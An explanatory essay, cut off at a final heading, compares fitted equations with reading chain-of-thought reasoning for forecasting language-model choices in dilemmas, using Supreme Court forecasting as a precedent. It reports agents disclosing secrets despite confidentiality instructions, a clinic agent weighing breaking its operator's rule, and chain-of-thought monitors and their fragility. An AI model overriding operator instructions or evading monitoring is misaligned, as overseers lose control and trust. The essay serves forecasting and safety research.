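# Predicting what a language model will choose: simple models of its past behaviour against reading its reasoning

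## What is being predicted, and how forecasts are compared

Companies increasingly run large language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, as agents that read mail, operate software and act with little supervision. These agents regularly meet cases that their instructions do not settle, and developers and users would like to predict what they will do. One method is to collect the model's past choices, describe each case by a few coded facts, and fit a small equation that turns those facts into the probability of a given choice. The other is to read the reasoning that most leading models write out before they answer or act. A reader who studies enough of it may learn how the model weighs one consideration against another, and so predict its next choice.

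Nobody appears to have directly compared a fitted equation with human experts who have read the models' reasoning at predicting what frontier models (the most capable of their day) will choose in dilemmas new to both forecasters. The available evidence comes from partial tests and from older research on forecasting human decisions, including a case in which a simple statistical model predicted US Supreme Court decisions better than legal experts did. The value of a partial test depends on what each forecaster had seen and how the researchers scored the forecasts.

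### A dilemma in a clinic's mail

Suppose a medical clinic lets an AI agent handle its mail. The agent opens a message from a patient who writes that his sister will regret what she did to him. His record mentions an earlier assault and includes his sister's address. The clinic's instructions forbid the agent to pass patient information to outsiders, and no doctor is available to decide instead. The agent can keep the record private or warn the sister.

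Both options in this dilemma are defensible, so the choice reveals the agent's priorities rather than its knowledge. Researchers have built large collections of such dilemmas. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday ones, each with two possible actions and a list of the values on either side. The paper also compares models with their developers' published principles. OpenAI's principles included protecting people's privacy, but its GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, tended to favour transparency over privacy and respect. A developer's published principles may therefore not be a reliable guide to what the clinic's agent would do.

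The closest experiment to the clinic's case is *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), which simulated an office where agents divide up work on behalf of employees. In each run, two agents learn from private messages that the people they serve refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment, and another agent presses them to explain their preferences. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents disclosed the secret. The rate fell to 29% with a general instruction to keep private matters private, and to 1% with a strong, specific one.

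The strength of the instruction is an example of a case feature, a coded fact about a dilemma. Some researchers build their test cases directly out of such features. The templates in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describe someone who witnesses an offence and must decide whether to report it, with one slot for how serious the offence is and another for how close the witness is to the offender. A fitted behavioural model is a statistical model with few parameters that takes case features as input and that somebody has estimated from a language model's past choices. For the clinic it might look like this:

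P(warn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 + 2 × (explicit threat) − 1.5 × (written secrecy rule)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The weights here are invented; in practice an analyst would choose the ones that best reproduce the recorded choices. With an explicit threat and no written rule, s is 1 and the forecast is a 73% chance of a warning. Adding the rule lowers s to −0.5 and the chance to 38%. The equation has three numbers and doesn't represent why the agent decides as it does.

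The rival approach uses the chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. A *monitor* is a person or system that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both to judge what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers now commonly use a second language model as a monitor, which can block an agent's action before it does harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended investing in monitoring chains of thought but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

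### Three bodies of evidence

Every forecaster sees the new dilemma, but forecasters differ in what other information they receive. Studies that look alike often differ in this respect.

The smallest file contains only a few hundred earlier dilemmas and what the agent chose in each. This is enough to fit a behavioural model, and a person could also use it to make predictions.

A forecaster can also be given the reasoning that the agent wrote for those earlier choices. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave several dozen models 640 trolley-style cases, each a forced choice about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They used the decisions alone to compute how often a model saved the larger group. They then sorted the reasoning under 16 kinds of rationale, some about outcomes (saving the most lives)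 and some about duties and fairness (protecting the vulnerable). Reasoning written before the decision leaned towards duties, while justifications written afterwards leaned towards outcomes. A forecaster who learns an agent's character from after-the-fact justifications may therefore form a different picture from one who reads the reasoning written before the decision.

Whether reading a model's reasoning helps predict its choices is a question about simulatability, which means how well an observer can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an outsider can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse. Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help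 Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their participants saw a question and a model's answer, then guessed its answer to a related question, first without and then with the model's explanation of the original answer. The questions were factual, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so the experiment bears on whether reasoning carries over to a related question, but not directly on a model's priorities. Reasoning is also harder to obtain for the strongest systems. Taraz and colleagues note that the two closed models they tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do not expose their raw chain of thought to outsiders.

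Finally, the forecaster may be allowed to read the agent's reasoning on the case being predicted. In the clinic, the forecaster would read what the agent writes about this patient and this sister before the agent sends anything.

### When the reasoning contains the answer

Suppose the agent's reasoning ends: "The danger to her outweighs the confidentiality rule, so I will write to her now." Anyone who reads that sentence can predict the warning without understanding the agent. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, called this label leakage, where the label is the output the observer is trying to guess. To detect it, they gave an automated observer the explanation without the question. If the observer could still name the output, they counted the explanation as leaking the label. By this measure, even explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the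 time on a dataset of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a dataset about how pairs of sentences relate.

An explanation that leaks the answer can still be a good explanation, as Hase and colleagues point out, but leakage spoils it as a test of understanding. They therefore measure how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy over the question alone, average this gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two averages equal weight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem when the leaking explanations are trivial. In an extreme case, an explainer could signal the answer to its partner by writing a full stop for one answer and a comma for the other. The paper's simpler alternative is to show the observer explanations for the training cases but not for the test case.

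Even this precaution can fail. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) withheld explanations on the test cases and replaced the names of the possible answers with codes such as "Class_1", so that the observer, again a language model, would have to learn from the examples. The explanations that scored best were deliberately empty except that they revealed what each code stood for.

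Forecasting a new case and monitoring a case in progress are therefore different tasks. The clinic's manager, deciding in March whether to let the agent handle the mail, needs a forecast about messages that nobody has written yet, so there is no reasoning about them to read. A monitor that watches the mailbox in April can read the agent's reasoning, and it helps if that reasoning gives away the choice, since a plain statement of intent is the easiest kind to catch. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. High accuracy at this task is useful to the clinic in April, but it is not evidence that reading past reasoning would have helped the manager in March.

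### Keeping score

The obvious measure of a forecaster is accuracy, the share of cases in which it names the right option. Accuracy means little without knowing how often a forecaster would be right by always predicting the most common outcome. In the office experiment, Taraz and colleagues ran 140 agents from openly available models at each of the three levels of instruction, and about 34% of all agents disclosed the secret. A forecaster who always predicts that the agent will keep the secret is therefore right 66% of the time. One who predicts disclosure only when there was no confidentiality instruction is right in 71%, 71% and 99% of cases at the three levels, or 80% overall, so using this single feature improves accuracy by 14 percentage points.

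Accuracy also treats a forecast of 51% and one of 99% alike. The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking instead, as the chance that a randomly chosen case of disclosure got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case of secrecy, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ranking the office agents by their instructions alone gives about 0.85. But a forecaster can rank cases well even if all its probabilities are far too high, and the clinic's manager may care whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A proper scoring rule takes this into account. It is a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by stating the probability it actually believes. The best-known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where disclosure counts as 1 and secrecy as 0. Forecasting 34% for every office agent gives a Brier score of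 0.22, while forecasting 71%, 29% or 1% depending on the agent's instruction gives 0.14.

These figures favour the one-feature forecaster in one respect, because the percentages it uses come from the same runs it is predicting. A proper test scores forecasts on held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) does this for small equations fitted to language models' choices between gambles. When the cases are dilemmas, they should also be new to the language model. Trolley problems are common on the internet, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without weighing anything. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring MoralChoice, a dataset of freshly written cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes the harder half of MoralChoice as cases in which both actions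 break some moral rule.

Forecasts made by reading a model's reasoning also need to be compared with forecasts made by a reader who has seen only the dilemma. People and language models use a lot of common sense when they forecast, and it is easy to credit the reasoning with accuracy that came from common sense. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, observers who had seen no examples or explanations still predicted another model's outputs correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The researchers had balanced the test cases so that always predicting the correct answer would have scored 50%.

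### The noise ceiling

Language models do not always make the same choice in the same situation, because most systems pick each word partly at random. The clinic's agent might warn the sister in eight runs out of ten and stay silent in the other two. A forecaster cannot know beforehand which kind of run is coming, so the best possible forecaster always predicts the agent's usual choice and is wrong whenever the agent departs from it.

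Suppose that the agent takes its usual option 80% of the time in half of all dilemmas and 95% of the time in the rest. The best accuracy a forecaster can reach without seeing the run, called the noise ceiling, is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5%. A forecaster who scores 84% has almost nothing left to learn, even though it gets about one case in six wrong. The ceiling does not apply to a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning on the case itself, because that text comes from the run being predicted and may reveal the choice. This difference alone may explain why a monitor scores 95% when a fitted model scores 85%.

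The ceiling varies between models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured the spread of repeated verdicts on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the options). GPT-4.1 scored 0.04 and Claude 3.7 about 0.06, both close to deterministic, while a DeepSeek model scored 0.16. All three are well behind today's systems. Moral dilemmas may be easier to forecast than other choices, since every model in *ABHBench* (2026) was more stable on them.

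Estimating the ceiling takes repeated runs, and a small number of runs tends to overstate it. If an agent chooses between two options by coin toss, the more common option in ten runs will account for 62% of them on average, so the agent will seem to have a preference when it has none. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put medical allocation cases to models in ten fresh sessions each and found that individual models often gave the same answer in a majority of sessions. If there were only two options, that would be weak evidence that a model chooses consistently. Researchers can correct for this by identifying the most common option in one batch of runs and counting how often it recurs in another.

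Many studies avoid the problem by forecasting a rate, such as how often the agent warns, instead of a single choice. Rates are much steadier. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) ran the same medical triage cases a second time and found that the average choice rate moved by 1.1 percentage points. On DailyDilemmas it moved by about 2.5. But the sister in the clinic's case will experience only one run, and even an excellent forecast of the rate can leave real doubt about what the agent will choose in that run.

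### How many dilemmas a fair test needs

Suppose the reader of reasoning is right 75% of the time and the fitted model 70%. How many dilemmas would it take to show that the difference is real? Both should forecast the same dilemmas, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general way to gain precision without more data. Only dilemmas where exactly one of them is right help tell them apart. Suppose these make up a quarter of the total, with the reader alone right in 15% of all dilemmas and the fitted model alone right in 10%.

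Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the gap in accuracy, 0.05, and V is the variance of the case-by-case difference, which is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power of the test, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. The formula gives about 780 dilemmas. If each forecaster had a separate set of dilemmas, each set would need about 1,250.

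The formula assumes that the dilemmas are independent, but they aren't, because all 780 are versions of three template sentences. Kotawala shows how much this can matter, using a leaderboard that ranks language models on exam questions. When every question was treated as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised that number to six. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for any new evaluation.

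Forecasting 780 dilemmas takes a fitted model only computing time, but it would take each human expert 65 hours at five minutes per dilemma. Hong and Roth's study with human participants used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. Even if those 350 follow-ups were fully independent, a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two such forecasters only if the gap were more than seven points.

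## What happened when statistical models competed with human experts

Nobody has yet tested statistical models against human experts at predicting a language model's choices, but such a test has been run on the US Supreme Court. The Court suits the purpose because its nine justices repeatedly choose between two outcomes and publish long explanations of their choices. Two political scientists and two legal academics set up the Supreme Court Forecasting Project before the term that began in October 2002. For every case the Court was due to hear, they obtained forecasts from a statistical model and a group of legal experts. They posted both online before oral argument, the public hearing at which the justices question the lawyers. The model and the experts both predicted whether the Court would affirm the lower court's ruling (let it stand) or reverse it, and how each justice would vote.

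### Six features against 83 experts

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) built the statistical model from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. They recorded six features of each case: the regional appeals court (circuit) it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of opposing party, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. They chose these features because each was available before oral argument and plausibly related to the outcome, not because a theory of judging called for them.

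They used this record to estimate classification trees, which are series of questions about a case in which each answer leads either to another question or to a forecast. The first question in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor is whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. If it was liberal, the forecast is a vote to reverse. If it was conservative, the forecast depends on the circuit, then on whether the US government is the opposing party, and then on the area of law. Two of the eleven trees identified cases likely to end in a unanimous liberal or conservative decision. The other nine, one for each justice, covered the remaining cases.

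Two cases about race in admissions to the University of Michigan show how little information the trees used. One concerned the law school and the other the undergraduate college, but they were identical on the six features, so O'Connor's tree forecast that she would vote to reverse in both. The forecast was right for the college, whose programme she voted to strike down, but wrong for the law school, whose programme she voted to uphold.

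The researchers recruited experts much as a client would, by looking at their writings and experience and asking knowledgeable colleagues. Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each forecast only cases in their own field, without discussing a case with the other experts forecasting it. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' written arguments, and could consult any other source.

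The statistical model predicted 51 of 68 outcomes correctly, or 75.0%. The experts got 101 of their 171 outcome forecasts right, or 59.1%. On individual votes the experts were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% against 66.7%, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. The forecasts first posted for the model differed from what its decision trees implied because of a programming error, and the researchers replaced them with corrected ones.

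The 59.1% figure counts each expert's forecast separately. The majority of experts was right on 40 cases and wrong on 21, with 7 ties, which gives 65.6% accuracy excluding the ties. A lead of about ten points over 68 cases is weak evidence. By the formula for paired forecasts in the previous section, a test needs about 300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap if the two forecasters disagree on 40% of cases.

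Both scores should also be compared with a baseline. The Court chooses which appeals to hear and tends to choose rulings it doubts, so it reverses more often than it affirms. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, put the share of reversals at 63% over 35 recent terms. In an average term, always guessing "reverse" would therefore have been more accurate than the individual experts and less accurate than the statistical model.

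### The justice in the middle

The experts could match the model on votes and still do worse on outcomes because a single vote can decide a case. When the Court splits five to four, a forecaster can be right about eight justices and wrong about the result. O'Connor was widely regarded as the pivotal justice, and the experts were least accurate on her votes and most accurate on those of the justices at either ideological extreme. The model was much more accurate than the experts on O'Connor, and also more accurate on Anthony Kennedy, the other justice near the centre, and on Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

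The experts told the researchers that they gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions, and large majorities dismissed three of the model's six features (the circuit and the identities of the two parties) as unimportant. The model used none of those opinions, yet at least for O'Connor, it made better predictions than the experts who had studied them.

Suzanna Sherry, a law professor who was one of the experts, thinks O'Connor's reasoning was the problem. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (Sherry, 2004) she lists cases from that term in which O'Connor, in her view, paid only lip service to precedent. A reader who took the precedents seriously would predict such a justice's votes badly. But the experts predicted every justice better than the model did in eight cases about the powers of courts, which mostly depended on technical points of procedure. Reading the reasoning helped there,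 probably because the reasoning decided the votes. The experts were right about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes 95% of the time, against 12.5% for the model.

Sherry also objects to the contest itself. She finds the role of the circuits inexplicable, because O'Connor's tree favours rulings from four circuits that, as far as she can tell, have nothing in common. She suspects coincidence. A feature can improve forecasts without anyone knowing why, and the researchers chose their trees by how well they forecast cases outside the fitting sample. But if nobody can explain a pattern, nobody can tell when it will stop holding, so her suspicion is a good reason to want more than one term of results. She adds that this term was unusual because, for the first time in the nine years these justices had sat together, the liberals won more of the close cases than the conservatives.

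Her complaint about coding is harder to answer. The project's researchers assigned about 34 of the cases to an area of law themselves, and the specialist whose scheme they were using changed 16 of those assignments when he recoded the cases. If careful people disagree on about half of a feature's values, the forecast depends partly on who coded them.

Sherry also notes that all three experts who forecast the outcome of a challenge to a law extending copyright terms expected the Court to strike the law down, but it upheld the law by seven votes to two. She suggests that copyright specialists thought the law so bad that they could not imagine the Court approving it. She also reports that she forecast three outcomes herself and got them all wrong, while the model got them all right.

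### Why formulas beat experts, and when they don't

According to *Introduction to the Symposium* (Epstein, 2004), the political scientist Gregory Caldeira would have been astonished by any other result, because psychologists had been finding the same thing for decades. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, that compared professional judgement with a formula. In all but one, the formula did as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) brought the count to 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The professionals did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on, which is a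 reason to doubt that a rich body of text will give a human reader the advantage.

The formulas could beat experts even without optimised weights. Robyn Dawes called such formulas "improper" in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same people as students (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Adding up test scores, previous grades and the quality of the applicant's college with equal weights gave 0.48. Weights fitted to one group of students and tested on another gave only 0.38, because a small sample produces unreliable weights. Most of the accuracy came from choosing relevant features and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

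Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) has the strangest result. He took 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted an equation to each clinician's own judgements. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses. The equations, which contained nothing but the clinicians' own habits, reached 0.31. A formula that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 explains how this can happen:

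r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is the correlation between a clinician's judgements and the truth. R_s measures how closely an equation reproduces the clinician's judgements, R_e how closely the best equation predicts the truth, and G how far the two equations agree. C measures whether the clinician's departures from their equation point in the right direction, a skill that no equation of this kind captures. People get tired and judge the same facts differently on different days. An equation is consistent, so replacing the clinician with their fitted equation sets R_s to 1 and leaves only G × R_e, which was 0.31. If a typical clinician had an R_s of 0.8, inconsistency would reduce 0.31 to 0.25, and the skill measured by C would add back only 0.03.

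Any gain an expert can make over an equation is in C, and Meehl gave the standard example of when C is large. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would still rely on the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. One of the procedural cases in the Court's 2002 term was similar. The question was whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a worker's lawsuit into federal court. All three experts correctly forecast a unanimous decision to affirm, while the statistical model, which had no feature for the wording of a statute, forecast a 5–4 reversal.

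It is hard to recognize a real broken-leg case, in which an unusual fact justifies overruling the formula. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that professionals who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones. The copyright specialists may have made this kind of mistake.

Goldberg's result needs care when applied to forecasting a language model's choices. His equations diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did, but forecasting a model's choices is like predicting the clinicians' diagnoses, including their mistakes. Goldberg could dismiss the clinicians' departures from his equations as noise, whereas a forecaster has to predict the model's equivalent departures. No one can do that if they are random, but someone who reads the model's reasoning might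 if they follow from considerations it writes down.

### Forecasting the Court since 2002

Later work on the Court has been less favourable to simple models. Katz and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any period, not just for one set of nine justices. They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many classification trees, and gave it 1,501 columns of coded data. It correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes over some 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. Guessing whichever result had been more common over the previous ten years would have scored 67.5% and 66.2%. In the most recent years, under Chief Justice John Roberts, the forest did less well relative to the rule of always guessing "reverse". Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, added the text of oral arguments and correctly predicted more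 than 75% of outcomes, about seven more cases a year than always guessing that the side that appealed would win.

Meanwhile, the human forecasters improved. In FantasySCOTUS, an online league, players predict how the Court will decide its cases. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that the players' combined accuracy was 76.36% for the term that began in October 2024 and 83.05% for the term before. Unlike the experts of 2002, these players can listen to the oral argument, read the commentary and wait until just before the decision to make their predictions.

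Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, writes that crowds of this kind had consistently beaten algorithms until his own model did better on outcomes in the 2024 term. He also refitted the older models and tested them on the same term:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| Six-feature trees of Martin and colleagues, refitted | 72% | 68% |
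| Random forest of Katz and colleagues, using only facts known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral arguments | 71% | 70% |
| Stiglitz's model with oral arguments | 82% | 74% |

Forecasts of outcomes based on the six features that had beaten 83 experts were no better than always guessing "reverse", and neither were forecasts based on 1,501 columns of data. Stiglitz had to simplify the original decision trees a little, because the Court's membership had changed too often to link one justice's forecast to another's. Even so, the old result now looks like a win over individual experts working without the oral argument, rather than over human judgement in general.

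Unlike the trees, Stiglitz's own model is a language model. He took an openly available one with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained it further on about a thousand of the Court's decisions. For each case, it received points that other language models had extracted from the lower court's ruling, the parties' written arguments and the hearing transcript. Its success is therefore no evidence for small equations. If anything, it supports close reading by a machine that reads every case equally thoroughly.

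The model got 46 of 56 outcomes right, only three or four more than the crowd, and the crowd was still better at forecasting individual votes. The model's probabilities were also useful. Its Brier score on outcomes was 0.16, better than the 0.20 it would have scored by giving every case a 73% chance of reversal. Language models without special training have also become competitive. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several of them got between 76% and 82% of outcomes right for the 2023 term, slightly behind the crowd. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four on every argued case of the 2025 term and concluded that the usual measures overstated how well they had done.

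### From justices to language models

A language model is in some ways much easier to study than a court. Martin and colleagues were limited to 628 past cases, but a researcher can put thousands of dilemmas to a language model in a day. The researcher can also routinely change one feature of a dilemma to see whether it matters, whereas no one could have O'Connor decide the Michigan law school case again with a different circuit of origin. Repeated runs of the same dilemma also give an estimate of the noise ceiling, which nobody knows for the Court. These advantages should help the fitted equation, whose main weakness is a shortage of data.

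Sherry's complaint about coding is much weaker when researchers build dilemmas out of features, because they know the value of each one. It applies fully to dilemmas taken from real life. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a patient's message to the clinic counts as an explicit threat, and two careful coders could easily disagree.

The reasoning differs more. A language model's chain of thought comes before its answer, while a justice's opinion appears after the vote and defends it. The experts of 2002 had mostly such opinions to learn from. The Court's closest equivalent to a chain of thought is the oral argument, where the justices show what troubles them before the case is decided. Epstein reports that the *New York Times* journalist Linda Greenhouse, who relied heavily on oral arguments, got 12 of her 16 forecasts right in the 2002 term, the same 75% as the statistical model,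 though she chose which cases to forecast. In Stiglitz's tests, adding the oral arguments raised accuracy on outcomes from 71% to 82%, a difference of six cases. Nearly all the benefit came from certain justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, and hardly at all for Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. Some language models may likewise reveal much more than others before they choose.

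But an oral argument concerns the case that the Court is about to decide, so it corresponds to what the clinic's monitor reads in April, not to what the manager could have read in March. The manager is more like the experts who had studied past opinions, and they predicted the pivotal justice's votes poorly. Past chains of thought might be a better guide than past opinions, since the model wrote them before choosing and they are less likely to be defenses of a result already reached, but we can't tell from the Court's history whether they are.

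Finally, the 2002 project depended on an unusually stable Court, whose nine members had sat together for eight full terms. When Stiglitz fitted the six-feature trees only to the two earlier terms of the present nine justices, the trees got 70% of outcomes right, three points below always guessing "reverse". Developers replace their leading language models every few months, which is like replacing the whole Court at once. An analyst can refit an equation as soon as the new model has answered the old dilemmas, but a person who has spent months reading the previous model's reasoning must first find out how much of what they learned still applies.

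## The case for simple models: fitting one system's past choices

Simple equations are easy to refit to each new language model, and they can also forecast well. Several research groups have fitted them to language models' choices and then correctly predicted most of the choices they had held back. The fits tend to be closest for the more capable systems.

### Weights for the clinic's agent

Suppose the analyst codes three facts about each worrying message that the clinic's agent handles: whether serious harm is likely, whether the clinic, as the agent's operator, forbids disclosure, and whether a nurse has asked for help. A logistic regression, the type of equation shown earlier for the clinic, gives each fact a weight. These weights are again invented:

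| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.5 |
| Serious harm likely | +1.2 |
| Operator forbids disclosure | −0.8 |
| A nurse has asked for help | +0.9 |

With all three facts present, the sum is −1.5 + 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.2, and the chance that the agent warns the sister is 1 / (1 + e^0.2), or 45%. If the clinic drops the prohibition, the sum rises to 0.6 and the chance to 65%.

The prohibition lowers the chance by 20 percentage points in this case. When harm is unlikely and no nurse is involved, it lowers the chance by only 9 points, from 18% to 9%. But it multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case, e^−0.8, or 0.45. This assumption keeps the equation small. Four numbers cover all eight combinations of the three facts, and eleven would cover the 1,024 combinations of ten. If the agent ignores the prohibition whenever a life is at stake, the assumption is false, and the analyst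 has to add a weight for that combination.

A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If each fact appears in half of the messages, 400 choices determine each of these weights to within about 0.45 either way, and 4,800 choices to within about 0.13. Researchers who test explanations also use equations of this kind as baseline forecasts, as in the ALMANACS benchmark.

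### Four attributes and a preference for option A

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted exactly this sort of regression to real choices. They asked four language models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes. The drugs, for example, had low, medium or high efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The equation was:

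log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is a fitted weight. The researchers estimated the five weights from 4,800 responses to 400 pairs of options, separately for each model and type of decision, and with the model's reasoning on and off. They then forecast 1,200 responses to 100 new pairs.

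The forecasts matched the model's choice 80.4% of the time on average. Always guessing "A" would be right about half the time, because every pair appeared with the labels both ways round. For GPT-5-mini, the forecasts were 82% to 89% accurate. Some misses are unavoidable noise, since each response is a single run.

For three of the four models, the five-number equations matched almost as many choices with reasoning as without, even though the equations don't use the reasoning as input. Averaging the published results over the three types of decision gives 84% without reasoning and 82% with it. Across all four models, the figures are 83% and 78%. Much of that larger drop comes from Ministral-3-14B, for which the researchers had to switch to a separately trained version to get reasoning.

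Freedman and Toni also asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The answer matched the attribute with the most weight in the equation only 61% of the time. In the oddest case, GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning, the equation predicted 87% of the model's choices, but the model named the equation's leading attribute in only 37%. A forecast based on its stated reasons would have used the wrong weights. The models weren't naming attributes at random, though. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never named it.

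This comparison is weaker evidence against reading a model's reasoning than it appears. The attribute that the equation weights most heavily is itself an estimate, and a one-word reason given with the answer reveals much less than a chain of thought. With reasoning on, agreement rose from 59% to 70% for the three models other than Ministral. The test also suits the equation unusually well, because the model sees only the four coded attributes. A patient's message to a clinic, by contrast, contains much that no analyst has coded.

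### Nine weights from the Moral Machine

The largest collection of fitted weights for moral dilemmas comes from work based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people in 233 countries made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models similar dilemmas and measured the influence of nine features, including the age, sex and number of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52 models. The newest study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), covers 75 model configurations and summarises each one's answers to 5,000–10,000 scenarios in nine numbers.

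Each number is an average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance of sparing a group when one feature of the group changes and everything else stays the same. For GPT-4, the effect of being human instead of a pet was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 in the human data. In a choice between two groups, an effect of 0.9 means that the model spares the humans about 95% of the time, so a forecaster who knew only that number would be right about 95% of the time. GPT-4's preference for women over men was weaker, at 0.4, so the same kind of forecast would be right about 70% of the time.

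These studies measure the weights but do not test them on new scenarios, so they are less informative about forecasting than Freedman and Toni's. The 2023 study also excluded every response in which a model did not clearly choose one of the two options. The clinic's agent has other options that a forecaster cannot exclude, such as writing back to the patient or leaving a note for the doctor.

The weights can change abruptly between versions of a model. An early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured the car's passengers over pedestrians with an effect of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by the same margin. A forecaster who kept the old weight would have been wrong in about 85% of such cases. GPT-4 barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024. An analyst can't know in advance how much an update will change the weights, so they have to refit the equation each time.

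Takemoto found that larger models have weights closer to those of people, and that models which reason at length are closer still. This gives the analyst a rough starting guess before a new model has answered anything. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance from the human weights by only about 21%, and size accounts for half of the variation between models. Takemoto also found that large models differ less from one another in this distance, and suggests that their moral judgement is more predictable. But a smaller spread between models does not show that any one of them chooses more consistently.

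A model's answers about runaway cars may also be weak evidence of how it acts. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied the same family of equations to models' actions. They estimated how 12 features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not, affect whether it does something unsanctioned. They also guarded against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to find a pattern and to confirm it. If this approach works, it is closer to what the clinic's manager needs than any set of Moral Machine weights.

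### One utility for every outcome

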